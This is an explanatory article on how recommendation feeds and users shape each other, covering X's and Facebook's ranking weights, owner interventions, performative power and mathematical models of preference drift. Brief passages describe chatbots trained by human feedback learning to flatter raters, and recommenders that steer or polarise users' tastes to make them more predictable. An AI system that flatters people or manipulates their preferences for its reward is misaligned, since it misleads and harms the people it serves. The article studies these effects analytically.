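# Feedback Loops Between Recommendation Platforms and User Preferences

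## How do a feed and its users shape each other?

A recommendation platform is an online service that picks a few items for each user from a stock too large for anyone to look through. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X recommend posts and videos, Amazon recommends goods, and Netflix recommends films. The ordered list that a user receives is the feed. The platform's software, called the recommender, predicts how the user would react to each item and puts the items with the best predictions at the top. These reactions, which include clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, are usually called engagement.

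The predictions rest on records of past reactions, and users can react only to what some earlier feed showed them. Today's output therefore comes back as tomorrow's data, which makes the arrangement a feedback loop. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe both halves of the loop in the same mathematical form. A user has an internal state x, which can stand for tastes or opinions, and

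x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)),

where y(t) is what the feed showed at time t. A similar equation describes the recommender, with the user's reactions as its input. The recommender's half holds by construction, since engineers build the software to learn from reactions. The user's half is an empirical claim. If y made no difference in the equation above, people would see different things because of the feed and go on wanting the same things as before.

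### From rated newsgroups to ranked feeds

Recommenders are older than social media. In the early 1990s, a system named Tapestry let people filter incoming messages by other readers' opinions, for example by requesting whatever a trusted colleague had marked as excellent. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that did not require readers to know one another. Readers of Usenet, a large set of public discussion boards, rated articles from 1 to 5, and servers predicted what each reader would like from the ratings of people with similar past ratings. The software also recorded how long people spent on each article, but the servers did not yet use the timings. Amazon adopted this method, called collaborative filtering, in the late 1990s and Netflix did so in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First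 Amendment Institute, 2023). Social media platforms adopted it later. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and in 2010 still ordered posts by a formula whose terms engineers set by hand; it began using machine learning afterwards. Twitter, now X, showed posts mostly in chronological order until 2016. That year, ByteDance launched TikTok, whose main feed depends very little on whom a user follows.

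The activist Eli Pariser gave this worry its best-known name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He warned of a web in which companies show people what they already seem to want, so that the screen reflects their interests and hardens their prejudices. Governments have since taken an interest in how platforms rank content. In September 2026, Australia was proposing to make platforms let users opt out of that ranking, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026).

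### One post, from upload to retraining

X has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in its commentary *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a partial release can settle the complaints about whose posts get reach. But the release does show the order of operations, and X (2026) describes them in some detail.

Suppose a stranger uploads a short video on mending a bicycle chain, and a user who follows no cyclists but has lately liked a few cycling posts opens the app. The software first draws candidates from two pools: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts by everyone else. For the second pool, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In a simplified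 version with two entries, bicycles and baking, a user at (2, 0.5) and a chain-mending video at (1.5, 0) give 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, while a cake recipe at (0, 2) gives 1. The video becomes a candidate, and the recipe probably does not. In real systems, the lists are much longer and the entries have no labels; training finds whatever numbers predict reactions well.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. The remaining posts go to a larger model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of each of fifteen reactions to the video. These include positive reactions, such as a like, a repost or a pause to watch, and negative ones, such as a block, a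 mute or a report. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates.

Such predictions are rather poor for any one person. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms in 2023, and a little over 5% on TikTok. But platforms have a lot of data to work with. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves reactions to more than half a million videos. Over many users, even weak predictions add up to a large effect on who sees what.

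The software then combines each post's fifteen probabilities into one score by multiplying each probability by a weight, which the platform's owner sets, and adding the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. It sorts the posts by score, marks down repeated posts from the same author, keeps the top of the list and runs a last check for spam and violence. Other platforms use a similar process but differ in the details. A comparison of five of them, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that all five select an inventory, rank it and then assemble a feed, with advertisements added at the end.

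When a user likes a video about bicycles, the like affects recommendations in two ways. It is immediately added to the user's history, which the model uses at the next visit, so the next feed may contain more bicycle videos even though the model has not changed. More slowly, engineers retrain the model on reactions from all users, which changes its predictions even for people who have never seen the video.

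### What one display can lead to

Showing the video had effects beyond the like, and they travel by four paths. The evidence for them is very uneven.

The most certain effect is on the record of users' reactions. Users can react only to what the platform shows them, such as the chain-mending video. De Pasquale and colleagues call the resulting distortion exposure bias, because a missing click may mean that the user had no interest or that the user never saw the item. Position in the list matters too, because people attend more to the top. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how items near the top attract traffic, which then keeps them there. Platforms can limit these distortions by sometimes showing items with uncertain prospects to learn about them, a practice known as exploration.

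A feed may also change its users' preferences. Someone with no particular feeling about bicycles might come to care about them after watching forty good videos. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point to psychological research in which liking follows behaviour. This makes such a change plausible, but it doesn't establish how much real feeds have altered anyone's taste, which is much harder to measure than clicks.

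Video creators also shape the feed. They can see which of their posts did well, and many earn money or status from reaching more people, so they make more of what the recommender promotes. This can change a feed even if the viewer's tastes and the ranking formula stay fixed, because the recommender has different videos to choose from. Narayanan suggests that very short videos stayed dominant on TikTok after the company lifted its length limit because viewers finish them more often, and a finished video is a strong signal to the recommender. This is a reasonable guess from outside the company.

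Feeds have most recently begun to influence generative models, the AI systems that write text and make images. These models learn from large collections of human work, which can include public posts and their votes and ratings. By the time a developer gathers the posts, feeds have already influenced which ones people wrote, which ones received votes and which ones went unread. When one owner controls both the platform and the model, that owner's choices about what to show, keep or train on affect both.

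### Biased data, preference shift and manipulation

A recommender can reinforce its own choices even when its users' preferences stay the same, though discussions of feedback loops often conflate this with other effects. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), a thesis that models a recommender and its users as one system changing over time, illustrates the distinction with a simple case. A recommender has two items to offer and learns that a user prefers one of them. It shows that item more often, so more of its records are reactions to that item, and training on those records leads it to show the item even more often.

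Suppose a user likes cycling and baking equally and clicks on half of the videos shown about either. Because of chance early clicks, the feed shows 90 cycling videos and 10 baking videos, and the user clicks on about 45 of the cycling videos and 5 of the baking ones. A recommender that only counted clicks would wrongly estimate the user's interest at nine to one in favour of cycling. Data can be biased in this way even when the user's tastes stay fixed. Dividing clicks by displays corrects the bias here, since 45/90 and 5/10 are both one half, but this correction is impossible for a subject the feed has never shown.

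Suppose instead that, three months later, the feed has changed the same user's tastes, so that they would click on 60% of cycling videos and 40% of baking videos. This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed. The gap is now real and the click records are accurate, so better statistics on those records will not remove it. A change in taste is not enough to show a preference shift, since people also take up cycling because of the weather or a friend. The claim needs some comparison with what the same person would have wanted under a different feed.

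Researchers add to the confusion by using "feedback loop" both for loops in which a model retrains on reactions to its own selections and for loops in which users modify their preferences. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of published remedies, concentrates on the first kind and treats the second as a separate type. A remedy that works on the first may do nothing about the second. The term "filter bubble" is also ambiguous, because a feed can narrow while its user's interests stay as broad as ever.

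Only some preference shifts are called manipulation, and people disagree about which. Lankireddy and colleagues give the example of a listener who finds a new favourite album through a music recommender. The software helped change her taste, yet hardly anyone would say it manipulated her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. The dispute over where manipulation begins is as much about ethics as about data.

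### Preferences, choices and rewards

"What a user wants" can mean more than one thing. A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. A reflective preference is what the person says they want after thinking about it, ideally with good information, enough time and no pressure. The two can differ even in everyday browsing. In his TED talk, Pariser, a progressive, describes making a point of keeping up with conservatives, and then finding that they had vanished from his Facebook feed. He had been clicking more often on his liberal friends' links, which suggested a different preference from the one he professed.

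Platforms rely mostly on behavioural data. Asking people what they want has its own faults, since they may misreport and the wording of a question can sway them. Franklin and colleagues note that industry largely gave up on users' ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. That is a sensible reason if the goal is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour reveals what people want. Franklin and colleagues also cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may be enjoying it or failing to stop, and because the behavioural record is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires an assumption from outside the record.

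To get from choices to numbers, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry rule. It gives each item a number r and takes the chance of picking an item to be proportional to the exponential of that number. For two items A and B,

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If A has r = 2 and B has r = 1, the chance of picking A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. With more than two items, the formula has more terms in the denominator and is called the Luce rule. In practice, people work backwards from observed choices. If users pick A over B 73 times in 100, the analyst infers that A's r is about 1 higher than B's. The inferred difference reflects everything that influenced the picks, including a better position on the screen, unless the analyst accounts for position separately.

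Such a number can serve as a reward, the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. In the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, the reward can be as simple as a click. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. A myopic system is rewarded only for the user's next reaction, while a long-horizon system is rewarded for the total over weeks or months, and so could gain from showing something that raises the total only later. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommenders as still largely experimental, which is a reason for caution about any claim that today's feeds plan ahead.

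Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to score answers in a way that fits those comparisons, usually by the Bradley–Terry rule, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The score estimates what raters would pick, so if raters tend to pick flattery over accuracy, the chatbot will be rewarded for flattery too.

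## Who decides what a feed is rewarded for?

In symbols, the weighted sum that decides a post's place in a user's feed is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the predicted chance of one reaction and each w is its weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a simulation study of X's ranking, describe estimating the probabilities as forecasting and setting the weights as a judgment by the platform. Engineers can check a forecast against what users went on to do. They have nothing comparable to check when someone decides that a reply is worth ten likes.

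A platform's owner decides how much each kind of user reaction counts, and that decision can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. If the owner counts a reply as ten likes, A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34, so B ranks first. If the owner counts replies and likes equally, A ranks first, by 0.11 to 0.07. The posts tie when a reply counts as three likes.

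Engineers usually choose a feed's weights by trying several settings on live users and keeping the one that improves a company-wide figure, such as time spent or the number of people who come back each day. Somebody also chooses that figure. In February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over social media's effects on young users, a lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, set out goals to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, Reuters reported. Zuckerberg answered that the company used to have such goals and has since changed its approach.

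### Facebook's points system

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to regulators and journalists in 2021. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post used them to report that in 2017 Facebook began counting an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes. In January 2018 the company announced a larger change, "Meaningful Social Interactions", which favoured posts that get people talking to one another. The Wall Street Journal published the internal points scale for this change, which gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment or message, with adjustments for how well the people involved knew each other.

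Facebook's change to the "angry" emoji shows how a single weight can affect what users see. By 2019, according to the Post, Facebook's own data scientists had found that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020 the company cut the emoji's weight to zero. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. A Facebook spokesperson told the Post that the company works to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with an unusual share of angry reactions, so that it can show less of it.

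The documents cover only particular years and omit the trained models that made the predictions. Meta's later public descriptions of its ranking systems list kinds of signals but not their weights.

### What three ranking changes did to political posts

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), working outside the company, estimated the effects of the 2018 change and two others. They recruited 1,115 American users, who shared lists of the public pages and groups they followed. The researchers sampled a tenth of these pages and groups and collected about 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023, which a language model classified as political or non-political. For each change, they fitted a statistical model to data from the period before it, projected what would have happened without the change, and took the difference between the projection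 and the actual figures as the effect.

| Change | Political share of posts | Number of political posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: more from friends and family | No significant change for two years, then up to 9.1% higher by the fourth | 4.2% higher in the first year |
| 2018: "Meaningful Social Interactions" | 15.5% higher in the first year, 22.1% by the fourth | Changed by less than 1% |
| 2021: less news and politics | No significant change | 0.4% to 0.6% lower |

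These are relative changes. Political posts made up about 18% of the total over the whole period, and a 15.5% rise from there would bring them to about 21%.

If the number of political posts stayed level in 2018 while their share rose, the number of other posts must have fallen, by roughly a sixth on these figures. Zaman and colleagues think that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that few people engaged with, while political posts remained because they start arguments, which produce comments. This explanation would fit the points scale well.

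But their data record what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed in anyone's feed. Ranking a post lower doesn't remove it from the page that published it, so a likelier explanation for the drop is that non-political pages posted less once fewer people saw their posts. The same limitation makes the 2021 result hard to interpret, since Facebook could have hidden a lot of political content without pages publishing any less of it. Zaman and colleagues cite other research that found news became less visible on Facebook between 2021 and 2024.

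Another problem with the 2016 estimate is that the political share rose only after two years, when Facebook had already made the 2018 change. That change may explain the later increase. The study is decent evidence that the mix of posts shifted after 2018, but weaker evidence of how much of the shift users saw.

### What X has published

X has disclosed more than any other large platform, though it took several attempts. The company, then called Twitter, first released ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought it. The published weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a reply was worth 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then responded to had a weight of 75, and a report had a weight of about −369. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from a New York University research centre, instead says a reply was worth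 27 retweets. The file may have changed in between, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions that the company had already updated it once and that platforms often adjust such weights.

The 2023 release lacked the trained models, many of the inputs and all the user data. Later versions were also incomplete. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the company's 2025 repository and listed 13 missing pieces that the public code relied on, including models, lists of labels and configuration values. In January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In July, Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

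The release of 13 August 2026 went much further and included the working weights, the filtering code and the code that trains the prediction model. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a like still counted for 0.5, but a reply now counted for 5, the same as a quote or sending the post in a private message. Copying the post's link counted for 20. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and a report −234.

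Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that this particular viewer will react in that way, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the chances are 0.005% and 5%, the report weight of 234 takes about 0.012 off the score and the like weight of 0.5 adds 0.025. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note the next day to correct this.

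The owner also chooses how to adjust scores after the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, describes several adjustments. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and the score of an author's second post in the ranking by 0.625. Under the August weights, post A in the example above scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If B comes from a stranger and is that stranger's second post, its score drops to about 0.08 and A overtakes it. X can also raise posts by new authors with small followings to around fifteenth place. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20, which rewards posts that friends are likely to answer. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X had also begun, a month before the release,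 to favour replies from people the reader follows.

X has continued to change the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the user Mick about the early December 2026 release, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the "not interested" penalty has become slightly milder since August, falling from about 86 likes to 79, even though its weight is more negative.

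Such changes may matter less than the invented example suggests. Li and Gao simulated the 2023 ranking system, using posts about the 2024 US election, and then applied the August 2026 weights. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. A plausible reason is that posts likely to attract replies are mostly also likely to attract likes, whereas A and B pull in opposite directions. The simulation covered only four reactions, so it can't show the effect of a weight of 20 on copied links. More drastic changes had larger, often unwelcome effects. Of the 2,083 weightings that Li and Gao tried, 74.3% shifted exposure towards news sources with poor records for accuracy.

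Important things are still missing from the public code. X supplied synthetic data for experiments instead of its users' records, so outsiders can run the ranker but can't reproduce the predictions it makes for real people. The company's head of product, Keith Coleman, stressed that outsiders can run it in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Mick also found that the December code omits the final switch for a new rule that would give posts no points for replies they fish for, and could only guess that X had turned it on. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that X's servers run it. Musk promised in July to let outside reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

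### When owners step in directly

An owner who wants a particular post to do well can bypass the weights. In February 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Musk was unhappy when a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew far more views than Musk's own. They wrote that engineers worked through the night and deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. With that multiplier, a Musk post scoring 0.001 would outrank another user's post scoring 0.9. Musk called reports of a boost false and said that six months of likes and views, relative to follower numbers, disproved them.

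The code released the following month contained labels for posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. Twitter's engineers deleted the labels and said they had used them only to collect statistics. Leibniz-HBI treats the early code as direct evidence of a preference for Musk's posts, but a label used to count posts doesn't raise their ranking, so the evidence for a boost comes from Platformer's sources. The institute argues more convincingly that, in the current system, any tilt towards some kinds of content would be in the trained model, where reading the code won't reveal it.

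Outside measurements have not settled the question either. Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after mid-July 2024. But a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump at that same time, which would have drawn readers to Musk under any ranking formula.

TikTok admits to promoting some videos by hand, but its public figure for the scale seems to conflict with an internal one. In January 2023, Emily Baker-White of Forbes described "heating", an internal practice in which staff push chosen videos into users' feeds until they reach a set number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views. Employees had used the tool to court influencers and brands, and some had promoted their own accounts. TikTok replied that it promotes some videos to diversify feeds and introduce creators,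 that only a few people could approve this in the United States, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of those in feeds there. Both figures could be right, because the first measures views and the second measures videos, and heating is meant to give a few videos a great many views.

In January 2026, TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, handed data protection, content moderation and the recommender for TikTok's US business to a joint venture, to satisfy a 2024 law that would otherwise have banned the app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture announced that it would retrain and test the recommender on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. Retraining changes the formula's predicted probabilities. The weights are a separate decision, and the announcement didn't include them. Within days, users complained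 that posts critical of the Trump administration were failing to spread, and the venture blamed a power cut at a data centre. Outsiders would struggle to tell from view counts whether a fault or a deliberate decision was responsible.

### The companies' defence

Platforms argue that they reward engagement because it is the best available sign of what people value. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made this argument in a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. Clegg wrote that users shape their own feeds through whom they follow and what they respond to, and that a company funded by advertising has no long-term interest in a product that leaves people angry or worn out. On this view, platforms set the weights to estimate what users want, and users who dislike the result will leave.

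The companies can point to cases where they gave up some engagement. When Zuckerberg announced the 2018 change, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and to find that time more valuable. In 2021, YouTube's engineering head, Cristos Goodrow, explained that YouTube asks samples of users to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". X's large penalties for "not interested" and muting serve a similar purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on such feedback in 2023 because it gives users a way to improve their own feeds.

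This defence is partly convincing. A feed full of posts that nobody reacted to would surely serve people badly. But by surveying users, YouTube admits that watch time alone isn't enough. Engagement also doesn't always determine which weights to choose, since Facebook's users were equally active at both settings for the "angry" emoji but saw noticeably different things. People also dispute how well clicks reflect what users want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) addresses this question for X.

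### Measuring an owner's power

If users leave as soon as a feed stops suiting them, its owner has little power over them, whatever the weights. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a way to measure this in *Performative Power* (2022). Take a set F of changes that a platform could make to its algorithm. For each user u, compare z(u), what the user does now, with z_f(u), what the same user would do under a change f. Performative power is the average difference under the change that makes it largest:

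P = max over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where N is the number of users, the sum runs over all of them, E is an average over chance, and dist is whatever measure of distance suits the behaviour in question.

Suppose three people spend 30, 60 and 20 minutes a day on a platform, and a change to the ranking would move them to 40, 50 and 20. Total time would stay at 110 minutes, so a company watching only the total would see no effect. The average change per person, ignoring direction, is (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 6.7 minutes. If no other change in F would produce a larger average, that is the platform's performative power, P. This figure depends on which changes F includes and how much time users have to respond. It describes what the platform's owner could do, not necessarily what the owner does. It also covers only behaviour, so a user who watches more cycling videos because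 they are at the top of the screen adds as much to P as one who has come to love cycling.

Hardt and colleagues show in a simple model that a monopoly has the most performative power, that personalisation increases this power, and that competition and good alternatives reduce it. This makes the companies' argument about users leaving testable. Performative power also affects what a platform is rewarded for. A platform with little of it can do no better than serve its users as they already are, while one with a lot can profit by steering them towards behaviour that pays better.

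Measuring P directly would require trying every change in F, which no outsider can do. The three researchers suggest starting with position on the screen. If moving an item from second place to first raises its clicks, and the platform could have made that move, the increase is a lower limit on the platform's power, because it could also have made larger changes.

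## What happens when a feed learns from choices it helped to cause?

A feed can become lopsided even if its owner never adjusts the weights. Suppose a feed starts by showing a user equal amounts of two topics, A and B. The user clicks on 60% of the A items and 50% of the B items, and these tastes never change. After each round, the software gives each topic a share of the next feed in proportion to its clicks. In the first 100 items, A gets 30 clicks and B gets 25, so A's share rises to 30/55, or about 55%. In the next round, A has more items as well as a higher click rate, and its share rises to 59%.

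The pattern is simpler in odds, meaning A's share divided by B's. Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two click rates:

odds(t+1) = odds(t) × 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 × odds(t).

After ten rounds the odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, which gives A about 86% of the feed. After twenty rounds A has 97%, though the user still likes the two topics almost equally. The starting point affects only how long this takes. A feed that began with 10% A would reach an even split after about twelve rounds, and A's share would then grow as it did in the first case.

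Dividing clicks by displays, as in the cycling and baking example, would not necessarily prevent this. If the software then divided the feed in proportion to the true click rates, 6 to 5, A would stay at about 55%. If it always put the topic with the highest predicted click rate on top, A would take over at once. So even when the estimates are right, the outcome depends heavily on the rule that turns them into a feed.

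### When tastes follow the feed

Now suppose that the user comes to like whatever the feed shows more often. Let s be A's share of the feed, and let the click rates be

A: 0.6 + k(s − 0.5)
B: 0.5 − k(s − 0.5),

where k is the strength of the drift. A gains ground whenever its click rate is the higher of the two, which happens when s is above 0.5 − 0.05/k. With k = 0.2, the threshold is 25%. A feed that starts at 30% A gets click rates of 56% for A and 54% for B, so A grows until it fills the feed, and by then the user would click on 70% of A items and only 40% of B items. A feed that starts at 20% A gets 54% and 56%, so B takes over, and the user ends up preferring B by 60% to 50%. The same person and the same software have produced opposite preferences.

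This happens only if the drift is strong enough to overturn the original difference in taste. If k is below 0.1, A wins from any starting point.

Boredom has the opposite effect. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, cite evidence that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too much alike. Swapping the plus and minus signs in front of k represents boredom in the two-topic example, because each topic then loses appeal as its share grows. With k = 0.2, A's share now settles at 75%, where the user clicks on 55% of the items on each topic.

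| How taste responds to the feed | Feed starts at 20% A | Feed starts at 50% A |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | Ends nearly all A | Ends nearly all A |
| It moves towards what the feed shows (k = 0.2) | Ends nearly all B | Ends nearly all A |
| It moves away from what the feed shows (k = 0.2) | Settles at 75% A | Settles at 75% A |

Both forces probably act on the same people at different speeds. A listener can grow fond of a band over several months and get sick of one of its songs in a week.

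### Models of drifting taste

Researchers have studied richer versions of this drift, and their conclusions depend a good deal on how they assume it works. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the drift depends on the user's reactions. Clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and passing it over lowers that interest. In a simple version, the user clicks with probability p and each reaction moves interest by one small step, so the average movement is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 steps. Interest therefore tends to rise in items the user clicks on more than half the time and fall in items they click on less often than that.

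Jiang and colleagues call this drift in a user's interests degeneracy. It is weak if the interests keep reaching points ever further from where they began, even if they sometimes return, and strong if they move ever further away without returning. The researchers worked out conditions for both kinds and simulated five recommenders. The more accurate recommenders made interests drift faster, presumably because they found each user's favourites sooner and repeated them. Adding new items to the pool slowed the drift.

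Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this leaves out most of what a recommender does. In the 2019 theory, every item comes up infinitely often, and a reaction to one item carries no information about similar items, which is exactly the information that collaborative filtering uses. Their own model multiplies a user's list of numbers by an item's, as X's software does, to get a score z. The software predicts a like with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), but the user's real probability is

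π = σ(z) + γ · α · r(z), with r(z) = 2.33 · z · e^(−z²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to recommendations, and α is the distance from the prediction to 1 if z is positive, or to 0 if z is negative. For an item with z = 0.7 and a user with γ = 0.5, the software predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the real chance is 83%. Retraining raises the score to match, but the formula then puts the real chance above the new prediction too. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the numbers describing the user keep growing and never stabilize.

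This follows almost directly from the formula. A recommender can settle only when its predictions match the user's real probabilities, and the formula allows a match only at a score of zero. The gap between predicted and real probabilities shrinks fast for items with strong scores. At z = 3 it is about 0.002 percentage points, so tastes could keep becoming more extreme forever without anyone noticing. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast this happens.

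Their simulations, some of which started from real film and song ratings, showed substantial changes within a few hundred rounds. Users' chances of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1, and the recommendations concentrated on items close to the users' original tastes. Even when as few as one in a thousand items in a simulated catalogue was objectionable, users who initially leaned towards such items were recommended more and more of them.

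Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose users for whom videos with borderline nudity had averaged more than a quarter of what they saw over a week. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively fewer of the videos than the control group, and its likes, comments and other reactions rose by up to 2%. The researchers take this as a sign that echo chambers can give users a bad experience. But the result is odd evidence for drifting taste, because if exposure had made these users want more of the videos, showing them fewer should have reduced their reactions. The rise looks more like relief from boredom, or a sign that the recommender had misjudged these users all along.

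Dean and Morgenstern use a rule in which people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. They represent a user's taste p and an item q as arrows of length one. The user likes the item if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and dislikes it if the angle is larger. After each recommendation,

p(t+1) is proportional to p(t) + η (p(t) · q) q,

rescaled to length one, where η is the size of the step. If the feed keeps showing the same item, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. Take η = 0.2 and a user who starts at 80 degrees and so is barely interested. Ten showings bring the angle down to about 42 degrees, and twenty bring it to about 8. A user who starts at 100 degrees, barely uninterested, moves just as far in the opposite direction. Two people who began 20 degrees apart end up with nearly opposite tastes after seeing the same item twenty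 times.

One consequence is that users soon come to like a feed's items a lot even if they only slightly liked them at first, so high ratings are little evidence of how well the feed suited them to begin with. Dean and Morgenstern describe another consequence, which they call mode collapse. If each user keeps getting the available item closest to their tastes, people's tastes cluster around the items on offer and the variety in between is lost.

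Personalised recommendations can also leave a user's taste roughly unchanged. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees from a user's taste, on opposite sides. Showing only one of them would eventually pull the user's taste all the way to it. If the feed picks between them at random, the pulls cancel out on average. Dean and Morgenstern prove that such mixtures can hold taste nearly still if the catalogue is varied enough and users become less impressionable over time.

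Randomness also matters in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues. Their recommender treats users' tastes as fixed, but those tastes drift towards what it recommends. The more it sticks to its current best guesses instead of choosing at random, the more it can polarise users. Under some conditions, it still learns their preferences correctly despite this error, but by then it has partly created those preferences.

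All these papers assume a rule for the drift rather than estimating one from people's behaviour, so they can show that a feed could reshape taste but not how much any real feed does.

### Accurate predictions, poor choices

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of models that change what they predict. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the bank's forecast may come true because of the rate it set.

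In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of prediction error. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk of any model, with each model's risk measured on the data it causes. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data it causes, so retraining returns the same model. Engineers who keep retraining until nothing changes have found a stable model, but it may not be the optimal one.

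The two-topic feed shows that a stable choice can get fewer clicks than the alternative. With drifting tastes and k = 0.2, a feed full of B is stable. The user clicks on 60% of B items and on about 50% of the occasional A item, so the software correctly estimates that the user prefers B, a preference the feed helped to produce. Yet if the feed were full of A, the same user would click on 70% of it. Testing a few A items would still favor B, because the user's taste for A grows with exposure. A system rewarded only for the next click would have no reason to accept fewer clicks while that taste develops, though one that planned ahead might.

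An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the optimum can be troubling as well. A model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability ½ + θX, where X is a known feature equal to 1 or −1. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where the last term is the prediction's effect on the coin. Retraining leads to a stable model with θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the average squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is optimal for whoever runs the model. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time when X = 1, and heads comes up exactly 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83% and gets 77%. Although its forecast is less accurate, its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its more extreme predictions move the true probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. In the same way, a platform that predicts clicks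 could reduce its error by making its users more predictable.

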